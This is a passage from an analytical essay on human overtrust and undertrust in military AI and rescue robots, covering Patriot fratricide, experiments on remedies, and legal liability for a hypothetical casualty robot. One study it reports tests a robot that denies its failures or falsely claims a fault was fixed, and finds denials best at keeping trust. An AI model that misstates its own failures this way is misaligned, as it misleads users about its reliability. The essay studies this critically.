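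This is a news report based on unnamed sources, not an official inquiry. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. It is also unclear from the accounts why officials took another look. If a planned boarding routinely triggers a review, a safeguard worked, though very late, but if somebody merely happened to be suspicious, the next such report might not be caught.

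The officials had more time than the Patriot crew, because a cargo ship moves slowly enough for someone to reread the evidence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. False reports with less dramatic consequences may never have been reread.

### The school in Minab

Early in the same war, in 2026, an American missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Military Times repeats CNN's report and adds that officials had not yet explained whether anyone had verified the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which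 draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

The role of AI targeting software is disputed. The military used such software to generate targets in the campaign, but that does not show that it selected this one or that an officer deferred to it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who hold people responsible. These sources are also mostly unnamed. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a case of misplaced trust in a machine until investigators publish how the target passed from the old intelligence to the strike. Investigators have described a failure to use current information, and outdated information could mislead either a person or a program.

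### What accident reports leave out

Investigators examine disasters and, occasionally, near disasters. When someone correctly follows a machine, there is no accident to report. An archive of accidents can therefore contain many cases of misplaced trust even if trusting the machine was usually right.

The Patriot record is unusual because it includes successes as well as accidents. It still lacks one of the four numbers needed to judge how well crews used the system:

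| | Enemy missile threatening a defended area | Friendly aircraft wrongly labelled as a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot fired | 9 | 2 |
| Patriot did not fire | 0 | Not published |

The two accidents alone don't show how well human oversight worked, because the number of times Patriot mislabelled a friendly aircraft and did not fire is missing. If that number is zero, Patriot fired every time it made this mistake. If it is 200, crews or other safeguards stopped about 99% of the mistaken engagements. Experiments avoid this gap because researchers choose when the machine is wrong and can count every response, as in the simulated drone strike.

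Refusing a machine's correct advice can leave even less trace. Suppose wounded soldiers disagree with a rescue robot's instructions 1,000 times, and the robot is right 900 times. The soldiers can't tell when it is right, and they follow it 800 times and refuse 200 times. They will wrongly follow it 80 times and wrongly refuse it 180 times. Suppose also that investigators examine every wrong instruction that someone followed, but only one wrong refusal in ten, because a man who stays in a dugout and dies looks like an ordinary casualty of war. Their files will contain 80 cases of misplaced trust and 18 of misplaced distrust. Refusal did more than twice as much harm, but anyone reading the files would think trust was the bigger problem.

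Hindsight distorts individual cases too. The RAF board knew that the object was an aircraft, so it could establish that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. If the object had been a missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot crew, and investigators might have criticised them for doubting their equipment. The crew should be judged fairly, on what they could have known in that minute.

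Finding a fault after an accident also does not show how much the fault raised the risk. The Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and Patriot batteries probably had poor communications on many nights when nobody died. To estimate how much either problem contributed, investigators would need to know how often it was present when nothing went wrong, which they rarely have a reason to check.

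Early explanations can be wrong as well. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew a lesson from a more recent shooting while the investigation was still open. Many observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. If the sources were right, the incident would be poor evidence about trust in Patriot.

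## Tests of measures against overtrust

After a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army introduced measures to keep people in control, but a Patriot then shot down an American jet. Safeguards that sound sensible can still fail, so researchers test them in experiments, mostly with students and simulated machines. They less often measure how much correct advice people reject after a safeguard makes them more suspicious.

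### A robot that explained itself

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot's explanation makes people more careful. They showed 176 adults a video in which a household healthcare robot tells a fictional user that it is 4 p.m. and time for medication. The user remembers the time as 5 p.m. and questions the robot. In one version the robot only states its information, while in the other it explains itself in detail, citing records that mention an iPad and the family's shared account. Participants then imagined being the user and said when they would take the medication.

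Of the 176 people, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the other time, and ten chose neither. Among those who picked one of the two times, 63% of people whose robot explained itself followed it, compared with 73% of people whose robot did not. If explanations made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The study found no reliable effect, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

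The explanation did change whom people blamed. Half of those who didn't hear it thought the user had made a mistake, compared with 22% of those who did. The share who suspected that somebody else had altered the robot's information rose from 5% without the explanation to 35% with it. Only 12 of the 35 people who suspected this followed the robot, compared with 55 of the 63 who blamed the user. An explanation may therefore help when it gives people a specific reason to doubt the machine.

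Wang and colleagues describe the results as a tendency towards overtrust, but they never say which time was correct, and a doctor might have rescheduled the dose. The participants also learned of the user's memory from a video, so it was weaker evidence for them than the sound of rising water is for a soldier lying beside it. They may well have been sensible to prefer an electronic schedule to someone else's recollection.

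### Winning back trust in a faulty robot

Robots can also give explanations after they fail. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 16 people who each handled 60 simulated hospital medicine deliveries, along with a counting task. For each delivery, they could steer a robot remotely or let it go by itself, in which case it succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure, the robot gave one of four messages, and the researchers used people's later choices to estimate how often trust moved between a high and a low level.

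| Message after a failure | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of any mistake | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Of the messages the robot gave after a failure, denials were best at preserving trust and long explanations were best at restoring it. A successful delivery restored trust 21% of the time, about twice as often as a long explanation. These estimates are rough, because each message would have followed only about 60 failures even if everyone had used the robot every time. The robot gave a message after every failure, so the study can't show whether any message was better than none.

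Keeping people's trust in the robot can lower their scores. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot always earned 30. Relying on the robot earned an average of 12.5 points, and the robot would have had to succeed 87% of the time to match steering. On simple deliveries, people with high trust always used the robot, and people with low trust used it 51% of the time. If 100 trusting people each saw a failure, about 94 would use the robot for the next simple delivery after a denial, and about 84 after an apology. The ten extra robot deliveries after a denial would lower their combined score by about 180 points.

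Repairing trust means getting people to rely on a robot again, while correcting trust means matching their reliance to how well the robot works. The two aims coincide if someone has fixed the fault. For example, a soldier who still refuses a robot after mechanics have replaced its broken antenna needs to hear about the repair. In the delivery experiment, nobody had fixed anything. One long explanation claimed that staff had cleaned a smudged camera and the mistake would not happen again, but the next robot was just as likely to fail.

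A robot's apology can raise trust even if the robot doesn't claim to have fixed the fault. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. When it failed to fetch a brick, their average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss, before the robot had done any better. When the robot apologised after a failed count, trust recovered 38% of the loss. Every student received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Ratings of the robot's friendliness recovered more than ratings of its competence.

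Friendly behaviour can also weaken the effect of seeing a robot fail. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search for coded cubes outdoors. For some students the dog found useful cubes, and for others it mostly failed. The dog either followed the student around and reacted to each find, or kept its distance. Each student then solved nine puzzles after seeing the dog's suggested answers, five of which were wrong.

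Students followed wrong answers from the attentive but incompetent dog about as often as those from a competent dog. They followed the dog less only if it had been both incompetent and distant. The researchers had told every student that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, so the study could not show whether the warning helped. A medic might likewise keep trusting a four-legged triage robot after several bad assessments if it stays close and responds to him.

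### Warnings and orders to check

Psychologist Linda Skitka tested stronger warnings in simulated flights for NASA in the 1990s. In the first study she describes in *Automation*, 80 students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when they needed to act. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, but on average they followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were.

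This study also shows that a warning would have increased total errors if it had made students ignore the aid altogether. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students without it gave about six more correct responses than students with it, but on the other 88 they gave about 11 fewer. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events and those without it to 83.7.

Skitka's second study tested remedies on 144 students. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third was taught about the mistakes people make with such aids and how checking prevents them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. On average, the first group obeyed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the lesson about mistakes made a reliable difference. None of the remedies reduced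 the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

The lesson prevented 1.25 errors out of six, but Skitka's results don't show how many correct instructions it made the students reject. Suppose the aid gave 88 correct instructions for every six wrong ones. If rejecting a correct instruction were as bad as following a wrong one, the benefit would disappear once the lesson made people reject 1.4% of the correct instructions.

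*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends that armed forces require human verification of lethal actions. A similar rule didn't reliably help the students who had to check the aid. Such a rule needs to specify what evidence the person should check and give them time to check it.

A more recent experiment also found that a warning made people check more but did not reliably improve their decisions. *Check the box!* (2023) had 93 people, mostly students, use an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Some people first read that such systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information. In the first of two tasks, they opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with eight for people without the warning. The warned group picked 4.4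 of the five best applicants and the unwarned group 4.1, too small a difference to be reliable. In the second task, the warned group did no better. They nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly. People who checked more tended to choose better, but the unwarned group was already choosing well, which left little room for improvement.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Another old remedy is to hold people accountable for mistakes. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested it in two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). Skitka's team later ran a flight simulation in which, according to *Check the box!*, people deferred less when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

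Accountability was less effective with pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computer-screen instruments fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there, so an investigator can't rely on a pilot's account of what he checked.

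In *Check the box!*, a third group read that they were legally responsible for the selection and would have to explain it afterwards. They did not check reliably more or choose better than the group without this notice. Shaw and Nave had more success with payment and immediate feedback, which a notice does not provide.

Accountability can also encourage undertrust. If an operator has to explain every casualty who dies aboard a robot, but not those who die waiting for one, she can protect herself from blame by refusing a good route. An army that wants accurate decisions would have to review refused missions as carefully as failed ones.

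### Practice with a machine that fails

Letting people experience failures in training can work much better than warning them. In a 2008 experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. All the students knew that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

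In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later, the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The first miss had probably taught the warned students what the others had learned in practice, though on a battlefield such a miss could kill someone.

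The training didn't help with a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who ordered it had looked at all the information that proved the aid wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but didn't make them watch for missed alarms.

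*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review of such experiments, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the results above if "prevent" means "eliminate", since Skitka's lesson and practice with failures reduced particular errors without removing them. The operator of a casualty robot would need to practise separately with lost links, misplaced casualties and bad routes.

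Such training has drawbacks. Students who had practised with missed alarms looked up information about 19 times a minute while nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14 for the others. An operator with several robots may not have that attention to spare. Frequent staged failures may also make trainees underrate a good machine. Suppose a robot fails in two of ten training runs but is right 95% of the time in the field. A soldier who is right 70% of the time, and for whom a wrong "go" is five times as bad as a wrong "stay", should follow the robot in the field but would refuse one that was right only 80% of the time. If he judges the robot by its training runs, he will refuse it in every disagreement, even though it will be right in 89% of them. Trainers should therefore tell people how often the machine fails outside training.

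### A second person

In Skitka's second study, reported in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), pairs of students did no better than students working alone. On average, participants obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. Pairs would have obeyed only about 29% if the second person had noticed wrong instructions independently and spoken up whenever they did.

The second student was supposed to help watch for problems, but looked at the same screen and also had 75 multiplications to do. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's attention explanation. A second person might still help if they had no other task and a different source of information. For example, a colleague watching live video from an aerial drone could notice a flooded crossing that the route map doesn't show.

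Adding a second checker takes a soldier away from other work and can also stop good missions. If two operators must both approve a route, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, nearly 10% of good routes will be rejected, assuming their mistakes are independent.

### Confidence figures and deciding first

A machine can show how confident it is in each piece of advice, but this is useful only if its confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose route software is right on 98% of dry routes but only 58% of routes with a water crossing, and one route in five has a crossing. Overall, it is right 90% of the time. A soldier who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of route could follow the software on dry routes and use his own judgment on those with crossings, which would raise his accuracy to about 92%. If he saw only a general label of "90% accurate", he would have reason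 to follow the software at crossings too.

The gain is only two points, and a bad display could lower his accuracy by far more. If the software showed low confidence everywhere and he always trusted himself as a result, his accuracy would fall to 70%. The software in the invented evacuation had no information about the rain, so it would probably have shown high confidence at the flooded stream. Showing the scan's age would have been simpler and harder to get wrong. People may also take little notice of a reliability label, as they did in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey.

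An operator could also make her own decision before seeing the machine's. This gives her a reason to search for evidence and exposes disagreements that she might otherwise miss. It doesn't ensure that she will keep her answer. Participants in the drone-strike simulation all decided first, and they still usually changed their decisions when the robot disagreed. The experiment can't show whether they would have deferred even more if they had seen the robot's answer first.

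Sticking to a first answer is not always good either. In the earlier example of 100 crossings, a person who stuck to every first answer would avoid seven of the errors made by the machine that is 90% accurate, but would reject 27 of its correct answers.

### An operator, a medic and a wounded soldier

An operator with several minutes could use most of these measures. Practice with each important type of failure has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from a small group of students. Before a mission, she could also examine recent pictures of the ground and only then look at the software's route, and a colleague could check the same ground from the air. These steps would help with the frozen picture and old scan in the invented evacuation only if they brought in newer information. If a casualty is losing blood quickly, she may have to skip the second check.

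A medic who has only seconds to act has to do most of the preparation beforehand. Long explanations are poorly suited to a casualty site, and two experts in the earlier patient-allocation study didn't read theirs. Once the medic reaches a patient, examining the patient before looking at the robot's list of injuries takes little extra time. But this can't help a badly hurt person whom the medic doesn't visit because of a yellow pin. In the earlier example, two of the 74 casualties without red pins needed urgent care. Even a ten-second look at each of the 74 would take one medic more than 12 minutes, during which people with red pins might die. A second medic or another pass by the robots would be a better way to find the two who needed urgent care.

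Training can't help a wounded soldier who never received it, and a general warning that the robot may fail gives him nothing to check. The warning could also make him refuse an evacuation he needs. About 92% of the Maul missions that loaded a casualty delivered him to the next stage of care. If a warning made ten such casualties refuse at random, about nine would miss a successful evacuation and one would avoid a failed one.

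The casualty would be better off if the operator gave him a specific fact and asked him a question. Before telling him to crawl to the stream, she could say that the scan is two days old and ask what he can hear there. This takes a few seconds if the radio works, lets him form his own judgement first, and gives her evidence that isn't on her screen. None of these experiments tested such an exchange with casualties.

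## Who answers when a robot's instruction causes harm

Even with well-trained operators, some wrong instructions will reach casualties, and someone will have to decide who is responsible for any harm. The law of war, military discipline and product liability each cover part of that question. Newer rules on military AI mostly concern weapons, so they are of little help when a rescue robot misdirects a casualty.

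### A death on a mined path

In a hypothetical case, a ground robot comes at night to carry out a soldier who has a shattered arm but can still walk. A ditch stops the robot 300 metres from his trench. Its software plans a walking route for him across the field between them, the operator approves it, and the robot's loudspeaker broadcasts an instruction to take that route. He steps on a mine and dies.

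Enemy shells had scattered mines over the field five hours earlier. A drone crew marked them on the army's mine map, but a dropped connection had stopped the robot's copy from updating. The software used the old copy, and the operator's screen did not show how old it was. She was supervising four robots, the number her commander had set, although the manufacturer had tested the system with two per operator. She approved the path after six seconds. The soldier had heard the shells open over the field without a proper explosion, but he couldn't tell her because the loudspeaker worked in only one direction.

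### The duty to fetch him

Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to take "all possible measures", without delay, to search for and collect the wounded. The duty covers an army's own wounded as well as the enemy's. It is a duty to try, so a failed rescue does not by itself breach it.

Robots change which rescue measures are possible. Without one, a commander could explain that he sent nobody to the trench because reaching it would probably have killed three stretcher-bearers. That explanation doesn't justify sending nothing if he has a working robot with nobody aboard, and leaving the robot under cover because he distrusts machines might breach Article 15. The invented army did send its robot, but a lawyer could still argue that the army fell short of all possible measures by guiding a man with an old map when it held a newer one. The argument would depend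 on whether anyone could have got the newer map to the operator in time.

### The operator and her commander

The operator did not commit a war crime. The closest is wilfully killing a wounded person, and she was trying to save him. She could still face charges under her own country's military law. In the United States, for example, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice covers dereliction of duty. Prosecutors must prove that she had a duty, that she knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that she failed in it wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. If her orders were to compare every path with the army's live mine map, and she had a minute to do it, spending only six seconds on it looks negligent. If the old copy was the only map she could open, looking longer would have revealed nothing.

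Command responsibility applies only when a person under the commander has broken the law. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, superiors answer for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have told them, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. The treaty binds Russia and Ukraine, but the United States has not ratified it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule for the crimes that the court tries. An operator's honest mistake about a path is not such a breach, and software cannot count as the subordinate because both rules require a person. If the operator had knowingly sent prisoners across the field to clear it, and her commander had known and done nothing, he could be guilty too.

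As the case stands, he answers for his own order. The earlier example of the operator who runs out of time for checks shows roughly how much that order mattered. When she supervised three robots, 1% of the routes she sent out were bad, and when she supervised four, 3.7% were. She would therefore have stopped 27 of every 37 bad routes she sent out with four robots, or 73%, if she had supervised only three. A civil court, which decides what is more likely than not, might accept that the order caused the death. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and 73% is well short of that.

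Even the 73% figure holds only if a check can reveal the mistake, so the court would first need to know what the operator could have seen.

The commander can also argue in his defence that an order may save lives even if it raises the error rate. Suppose each robot makes ten trips and each good route brings in a casualty who would otherwise die. Three robots would complete about 30 good routes and almost no bad ones, while four would complete 38 or 39 good routes and one or two bad ones. His case would be much weaker if he hadn't known about the two-robot tests because he hadn't read the manual, or if another trained operator had been free that night.

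### The manufacturer and the state

A manufacturer must ordinarily make its design reasonably safe and warn users of dangers it knows about. Military contractors have extra protection in the United States. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

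The invented case would probably depend on whether the company had warned the army. If the company's engineers had seen the map stop updating in tests and told nobody, the company would lose this defence. If they had told the army, and the army had bought the robot anyway, the army would bear more of the responsibility.

The family would also want to show that a safer design was feasible. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, relays a report that the software company Palantir changed its Maven targeting system after the strike on the school in Minab. The upgrades are meant to make Maven recheck the intelligence it relies on before it makes a recommendation. This suggests that engineers can build in a check for old data, though a later fix doesn't prove that the earlier design was negligent.

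Suing the state may be harder than suing the company. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American courts have barred claims against the government for injuries incident to military service. British courts allow more of these claims. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims about equipment and training, including one over a soldier who died when one British tank fired on another. The judges left combat decisions much better protected. A British family could therefore challenge the purchase of a system that hid the age of its map more easily than the operator's six-second decision. The commander's four-robot rule would be easier to challenge if he had set it weeks before than if he had set it that night.

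Under international law, a state is responsible for what its soldiers do as members of its forces. But another state usually brings the claim, and in this case no other state has lost anybody.

| | Owed to the soldier | Evidence of fault | Evidence against fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A real check in the time she had | She could open the live map and had time to | Her only map was the old copy |
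| Commander | Orders and staffing that left time for checks | He knew of the two-robot tests, or of complaints about workload | Fewer robots would have left more casualties behind |
| Manufacturer | A reasonably safe design and honest warnings | Test records of failed updates that it did not share | A written warning that the army accepted |
| State | All possible measures to collect him, and equipment fit for the job | It never tested the robot with a lost connection | Realistic tests, and prompt repair of known faults |

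Most of this evidence exists only if somebody decided to keep it. If a log records the operator's approval but not the map on her screen, investigators cannot use it to judge whether she could have known that approving was a mistake.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US military's main rule on autonomy would not apply to this robot. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapon designs allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms, whether a person or software steers them, and systems that are not weapons. The previous version (Department of Defense, 2012) also excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms".

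The 2023 text still seems to be current. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update. In July, Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, three months after the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so legislators could learn of a new version before the public does.

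Mounting a machine gun on the robot would bring it under the directive, but would do little to protect the soldier from a harmful instruction. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A robot whose instructions lead a soldier onto an enemy mine has not used force, so the definition does not cover this harm. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would greatly widen the directive but still leave out casualty robots.

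Some of the directive's requirements would suit rescue robots well, however. It requires screens to give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and to show which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. A display built to that standard should have shown that the map had stopped updating. An army could put the same wording in its contracts for rescue robots without waiting for a new directive.

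Broader American policies do cover unarmed systems, but they are weaker. The June memorandum requires all AI used in national security work to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. But it creates no legally enforceable rights, so the soldier's family could not rely on it in court. Its passage on commanders' accountability concerns civil liberties and privacy rather than injuries.

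The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten AI projects. Officials on four projects said that their requirements did not match the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. Without that monitoring, nobody could later prove how often a route planner, for example, sent people the wrong way. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

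British and NATO policies are broader than the American rule because they apply to AI in defence generally, so they would cover the casualty robot. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, compares the three. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. Neither phrase makes clear whether one operator may supervise four such robots.

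### The EU's AI Act and the talks in Geneva

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act seems designed with the operator in mind. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. However, Article 2(3) exempts from the whole Act any AI system supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

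The Act exempts only systems used exclusively for military purposes, so some military robots are still covered. If a company sells one triage robot to both armies and ambulance services, the civilian version must comply, and the Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. A route planner for walking casualties is harder to classify. The recitals add that the Act covers a military system used, even temporarily, for civilian or humanitarian purposes. An EU army that sent its ammunition robot to rescue a stranded civilian might therefore have to treat it as a civilian system during the rescue. Ukraine is not an EU member, so the question did not arise near Lyman.

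Even where Article 14 applies, making operators aware of automation bias may help little, as the experiment with job applicants described earlier suggests. The operator in the hypothetical example needed to know the date of the map far more than she needed a reminder about automation bias.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a new rule on human control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate refers to developing an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop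 international 'killer robots' pact*.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines them as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to ban any that people cannot meaningfully control. Even a strict treaty of this kind would not cover a robot that gives walking directions, because it does not select or engage targets.

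### Ammunition one day, casualties the next

Suppose the robot in the example had also carried mortar rounds forward that evening, as many Ukrainian robots do before they bring a casualty back. Defense News quoted an officer in Ukraine's 58th Brigade who listed laying mines and evacuating the wounded among the tasks of the country's unmanned forces.

Article 35 of the First Geneva Convention protects transports of the wounded in the same way as mobile medical units, which the enemy may not attack. Additional Protocol I defines a medical transport as one that a competent authority has assigned exclusively to medical purposes. The assignment can be temporary, but it must be exclusive throughout. A robot previously used for other work can therefore qualify if it does only medical work during the assignment.

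| What the robot is doing | The robot | A wounded person aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Taking ammunition forward | Lawful target | – |
| Driving back empty, free for any task | Probably a lawful target | – |
| Assigned only to casualties until dawn | Protected | Protected |
| Bringing back a casualty and a broken mortar | Probably a lawful target | Protected from direct attack |

The casualty is protected as a wounded man who has stopped fighting, whatever he is lying on. In the last row, however, an enemy may attack the robot and hit him. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must weigh harm to wounded soldiers against the military gain, as he must with civilians. Carrying the casualty's rifle does not make the robot a target, because the Convention allows for small arms taken from the wounded. If the casualty shoots at a drone from the robot, as some Ukrainian casualties have had to, his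 protection becomes much less certain.

An enemy pilot usually can't tell which row applies. A red cross would help him, but the Convention reserves the emblem for medical use, so a crew that left it on for an ammunition run would be misusing it and giving the enemy a reason to distrust the next emblem. An army that wants protection for its robots could keep some for casualties only. It could also give each a written medical assignment with a start and end time, and cover the emblem outside those hours. While reserved for casualties, a robot may not carry water or ammunition forward, so it runs empty for half of each trip. A commander who doubts that the enemy respects the emblem may reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the lost capacity.

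None of this would have saved the soldier in the field, because a mine works the same way whether the vehicle is an ambulance or an ammunition carrier. The evening's delivery may still matter to an investigator, because if it drew the enemy's attention to the field, someone should have expected mines there.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry about harms for which nobody is responsible, unlike the invented death discussed so far, which has too many possible culprits. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, assumes that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and control it. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

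The mined path leaves no gap in responsibility, because the software used an old map as its makers had programmed it to, and several people could have prevented that. A gap could arise only if the software learned from experience. Suppose that, over weeks of successful trips, it had learned to favor ground with fresh footprints, because people usually walk where it is safe. Nobody had written this rule or noticed it. The software might then choose a path marked by the footprints of the enemy soldiers who laid the mines.

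Anyone who deploys learning software can predict that it will make some mistakes, even if nobody could have predicted this one. The army would therefore still have to answer for how it tested the software, how many robots it gave each operator, and whether it watched for odd routes. If it did all of this well and a man died anyway, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true when a careful human guide takes a reasonable path and steps on a mine, and few people would conclude from such a death that armies should stop using guides.

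In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that no one can be when weapons choose their own targets. Programmers cannot control which targets the weapon later selects. The officer who sends it cannot either, so blaming him becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

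The invented robot only proposes paths, and a person approves them, so his argument doesn't apply as it stands. It would come closer to applying if the robot had no operator, but his conclusion would be much harder to accept for a rescue than for an attack. If ten casualties will die where they are, and an autonomous robot can bring out nine, refusing to use it because nobody could fairly be blamed for the tenth death would leave those nine to die. Unlike the target of a weapon, a casualty can also agree to the risk, as Ukrainian commanders have asked some to do, though that agreement would mean more if the casualty had been told how old the robot's map was.

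Other writers reply that somebody higher up always remains answerable. Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* that commanders decide where, when and under what limits a machine operates, so responsibility spreads along the chain of command. This argument fits the four-robot order well. It fits less well if the manufacturer hid the fault from the commander, because he can have authority over a machine without knowing what is wrong with it.

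Crootof (2016) proposes in *War Torts* that states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime. In the case of the mined path, the family would receive compensation without anyone having to prove what the operator was thinking, and having to pay would give the army a reason to fix its maps. But the payment would not show which people or procedures the army should change. The proposal would also require new law in the United States, where *Feres* would bar the family's suit.

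### The operator as a crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) is more concerned about where blame ends up than about it disappearing. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, she argues that a person in a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, much as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and handed control to a confused crew.

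The invented operator is in this position. Her name and the time of her approval are in the log. The decision not to display the map's age is somewhere in the company's design files, and the staffing order may be in an old email, so an investigator in a hurry will find her first. Punishing her would still leave the next operator with four robots and a screen that doesn't show the map's age.

More soldiers may soon be in her position. US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and the army in the invented case would describe its operator the same way.

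People in the loop do not always take the blame. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. The idea that operators are unfairly blamed for a system's failures can also excuse too much. An operator who had one robot, a live map and five free minutes, but approved the robot's path without looking, would deserve blame even if the rest of the system were badly designed.

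To tell the two situations apart, investigators could give 20 trained operators the same screens and the same four robots, and mix the fatal path in with good ones so that nobody expects it. If 16 of them approve the fatal path, replacing the operator will not prevent the next death. If only two do, the case against her is much stronger.

### Meaningful human control

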